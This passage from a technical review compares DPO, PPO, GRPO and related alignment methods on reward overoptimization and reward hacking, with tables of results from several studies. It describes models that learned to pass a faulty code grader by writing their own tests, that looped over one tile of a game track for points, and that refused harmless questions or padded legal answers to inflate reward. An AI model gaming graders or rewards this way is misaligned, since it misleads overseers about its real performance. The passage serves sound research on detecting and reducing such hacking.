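In this comparison, DPO's win rate on Llama3.1-8B was higher than GRPO's had been even before the decline, although DPO's proxy reward was lower. But the DPO runs ended after a tenth or a fifth of the data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained for a full pass and got different results.

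In one study, researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the dataset's own. As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. In runs with a low β, the win rate peaked after only a quarter of the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fits these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fits about as well as their formula.

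DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so the decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to how little the loss determines. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The data contain a single comparison, in which the first answer beat the second. If the policy gives these two answers probabilities a and b, DPO's loss is

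$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss is zero whenever the policy sometimes gives the first answer and never gives the second. A policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the unseen third answer 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always gives the first. PPO's objective rules that policy out because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that gives an answer the reference model never gives.

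Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can find also minimises DPO's loss, but that some policies that minimise DPO's loss are ones PPO cannot find. The theorem overstates PPO's advantage because it treats PPO as an exact maximiser. A real language model also gives no answer a probability of exactly zero, so at a low β PPO's optimum can favour a rare, overrated answer, as DPO's can.

The toy experiment, with eight prompts and eight possible answers, is fairer to DPO because the reward model also scored some answers missing from the data too highly. DPO raised the probability of one such answer from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's KL penalty kept these answers rare.

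The shape of the loss matters as well. Write z for the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one, which is β times the difference between their log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues compared

$$\text{DPO: } -\log\sigma(z)\qquad\text{IPO: } (z-1)^2\qquad\text{SLiC: } \max(0,\,1-z)$$

At a lead of 5, DPO's loss is 0.007 and still falls slightly if the lead grows. SLiC's loss is zero and gives no incentive to change the lead. IPO's loss is 16, so training reduces the lead towards 1. IPO overoptimized less than the other two, and its performance hardly declined with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. All three used the same preference data, so the improvement came from the objective.

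The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to decline almost at once. A penalty for long summaries did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. Neither DPO's loss nor its accuracy at predicting the labelers' choices had much relation to the win rate, so these ordinary statistics did not reveal the overoptimization.

### Tuned PPO against DPO

By early 2024, DPO and similar methods held many of the best results on academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude had been trained with PPO. Xu and colleagues suspected that the benchmark results reflected badly configured PPO. They tested its components and found that the most important were normalised advantages, large batches, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy as a moving average. With these, PPO beat the other methods in every test, from dialogue to competitive programming. On the CodeContest benchmark,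 their 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4% of problems with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 samples, compared with 16.4% for DeepMind's larger AlphaCode model.

Part of PPO's lead may come from the moving reference model, which also loosens the objective, much as periodic resets do. DPO also did better in these tests when its training pairs were more like the model's own answers, and fresh preference data can reduce that mismatch without PPO.

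*Unpacking DPO and PPO* compared the two algorithms using the same preference pairs. Training started from Tülu 2, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, and the scores come from 11 benchmarks. Each cell shows DPO's score, then PPO's.

| Preference data | Overall | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 → 57.3 | 42.4 → 46.4 | 92.0 → 92.6 | 56.2 → 54.2 |
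| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 → 55.9 | 45.9 → 46.4 | 67.3 → 79.4 | 58.5 → 55.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 → 57.9 | 44.2 → 45.9 | 93.4 → 92.8 | 60.0 → 58.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 → 58.7 | 39.0 → 45.6 | 93.3 → 92.6 | 68.1 → 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 → 62.2 | 45.9 → 47.7 | 91.9 → 91.8 | 69.3 → 71.5 |

PPO scored higher overall on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average, and led consistently in coding. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to prefer more toxic answers. PPO lost 2.5 points in truthfulness, with the largest drop on Nectar. A reward model that overrates confident false answers could cause such a drop, but the benchmark scores alone can't establish that.

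The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Among PPO's settings, the researchers single out β as important to tune.

They also found that better reward models did surprisingly little for PPO. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the gain from best-of-n from 5.8 points to 10.3, but PPO's overall score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that 0.6-point increase came from school mathematics. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on more varied data raised its score on RewardBench, a test for reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it was slightly worse.

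This seems to conflict with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that larger reward models helped PPO a great deal. But that benefit appeared mainly at low β, so the penalty here may have been too strong for a better reward model to matter much.

### How much reward each nat buys

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO with the theoretical maximum gain in reward for a given KL divergence. They aligned Zephyr-7B for safety and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model for summarisation, running 13 configurations of each algorithm for safety and 15 for summarisation. The table shows the highest gain in the reward used in training, within a KL divergence of about 9 nats for safety and 8 nats for summarisation.

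| | Safety | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n, up to 10,000 samples | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, worst to best run | 1.886 to 2.117 | 0.175 to 0.282 |
| PPO, worst to best run | 0.918 to 2.084 | 0.011 to 0.214 |

On safety, the best GRPO run only slightly beat the best PPO run, with both at about three-quarters of the limit. GRPO led more clearly on summaries. PPO's bad runs were much worse than GRPO's, and small changes in settings could cause them. For example, on safety, with β at 0.05 and one pass over each batch, lowering the learning rate from 3×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ raised PPO's gain from 0.918 to 1.908.

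Some of this difference in spread comes from the design of the sweeps. On safety, the PPO runs used batches of 32 and the GRPO runs batches of 256, so PPO's updates were probably noisier. The GRPO runs also covered a narrower range of learning rates. Two GRPO runs with the same listed settings gained 2.104 and 1.909, a gap nearly as wide as GRPO's whole range of gains, so a single run isn't enough to judge a setting reliably.

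The cutoff at 8 nats of KL divergence can also make a run look worse than it was. On summaries, lowering PPO's β from 0.007 to 0.005 reduced the recorded gain from 0.163 to 0.011. That run may have failed, or the weaker penalty may have let the policy pass the cutoff before it had gained much, in which case the table omits any later gain.

As Gao and colleagues warned, KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Suppose the reference model opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the trained policy opens all of them that way. That habit alone adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, of KL divergence, half the range in the safety experiment. Best-of-n makes such habits more common only if they raise the reward model's score, whereas training can do so by accident.

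These gains are in the reward that training maximised, so a low gain is a sign of inefficient optimization, not reward hacking. Because best-of-n is the most efficient method in the table, it can also exploit any flaw in the reward model with the least KL divergence.

### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO with the same settings

By contrast, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, gave every method nearly identical settings. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which answer questions about images, with GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, but did not test PPO. They used a deliberately absurd reward: one exact refusal sentence earned 5 points, any other reply containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1, and everything else lost 1, with a further penalty for long replies. A 235-billion-parameter model then judged how many answers were hacks, such as a stock refusal of a harmless question.

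GRPO's hacking rate was 48–53% across models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and RLOO's was 67–68%. DAPO's rate fell as models got larger, from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable.

That advice goes further than the experiment supports. With this reward, the hack is the only thing to learn, so the method that learns fastest will hack most. In the runs with the 2-billion-parameter model, RLOO reached a high reward first and GRPO last. If the reward were mostly correct, GRPO's slowness would also delay useful learning.

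The same β can also restrain two methods to different degrees. Basic RLOO and GRPO both used a β of 0.04 for the penalty on moving away from the reference model, but GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose one of eight answers is the exact refusal and scores 5, while the other seven score −1. The refusal's advantage is 6 under RLOO but only 2.6 under GRPO, so in such a group the penalty was more than twice as strong relative to the reward under GRPO.

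The reason for DAPO's improvement is also uncertain. Yao and colleagues credit its separate upper and lower clip limits, but their appendix lists only one clip range, 0.2.

Another part of the study kept GRPO and changed the reward. A simple reward that depended mainly on whether the model refused produced a hacking rate of 42.6% at 2 billion parameters. A version that gave credit for matching a reference answer and had more balanced scores for refusals reduced the rate to 25.5%. At 32 billion parameters, the rates were 18.3% and 11.9%. The judge saw the same reference answers, which may have favoured the second reward. Adding credit for words that describe the image made hacking slightly more common at every size, because the policy could mention objects without using them in its answer.

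### Exploits that GRPO found in programmed rewards

Three more experiments from 2026 used GRPO with rewards computed by ordinary code. They had no value model or learned reward model, so reward hacking can occur without either.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words, and gave no credit for correct answers. Accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, almost entirely because of missing answers. The share of replies with a readable "yes" or "no" fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

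Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, but they also acknowledge a more mundane explanation, that replies grew until the token limit cut off the answer at the end. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, but replies were limited to 256 tokens. A test with a higher limit would distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, the policy did what the reward favored, so the optimizer did not cause the problem.

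Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems with a faulty grader that let the model write its own test function and accepted any program whose test function ran without an error. The model never exploited this flaw before training, but afterwards it did so in between 42% and 55% of its answers, depending on the system prompt. A prompt that forbade exploiting it hardly helped.

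These are the results under the system prompt used in training:

| Method | Correct solutions | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The ordinary penalty stopped the exploit but also prevented most of the gain in accuracy, much as early stopping would. Zhao and colleagues then applied the penalty only to answers the model gives without a system prompt, which left the model freer to change under the training prompt. The exploit almost disappeared, and accuracy stayed close to that of plain GRPO. The differences in accuracy are uncertain because plain GRPO's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The difference in exploits is far too large to be noise, and it came from changing the objective while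 keeping the same grader and algorithm.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts a set of small grid games into text. In one, an agent is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Qwen2.5 models trained with GRPO learned to step back and forth over a single tile. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 points of proxy reward, while their true reward ended near zero. The 14-billion-parameter run stopped before it had fully converged.

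Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, because the models found the quick payoff before they had completed a lap. The outcome was the same on two other games with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that compares actions taken from the same position and can therefore assign credit step by step, as a value model is meant to do. A small bonus for unpredictable actions did not help either, and a large one made the output incoherent.

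The reward is also part of the problem. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, completed laps without any training on the game but earned only about 24 points of proxy reward. If the trick earns 22 points and completing laps earns 24, GRPO would only weakly favor laps, even with thorough exploration.

### Unequal tuning and AI judges

Whether PPO wins a comparison seems to depend partly on who tunes it. Ahmadian and colleagues, who were arguing for RLOO, tried two learning rates for PPO and found it weak, while Xu and colleagues found it strong after studying its components in detail. Even without bias, trying more runs tends to produce a higher best score. If a method's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of three runs will on average be 0.8 points above the mean, and the best of 13 will be 1.7 points above.

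Giving every method the same number of runs would help if the settings covered equally wide ranges, but the methods would still use different amounts of compute. A DPO run generates no rollouts, so the same amount of compute allows more runs with DPO than with PPO. A team choosing a method with limited compute should compare the best result per GPU-hour, including failed runs, but none of these comparisons reports that.

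Most of the win rates and hacking rates come from AI judges, which can be biased. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, PPO led DPO by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model picks the better answer, but by an average of only 0.1 points across the instruction-following category that includes this benchmark.

Two of the researchers on Fu and colleagues' team checked their judge, GPT-5-nano, by comparing 200 pairs of answers themselves. They preferred the policy's answer 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. Each agreed with GPT-5-nano on about 75% of pairs, and they agreed with each other on 78%. But all the pairs came from PPO runs with reward shaping on Gemma2-2B, where the win rate had improved steadily. The check therefore gives little evidence of how well the judge handles answers from a policy that has been exploiting its reward model, and the table of failures depends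 on those answers.
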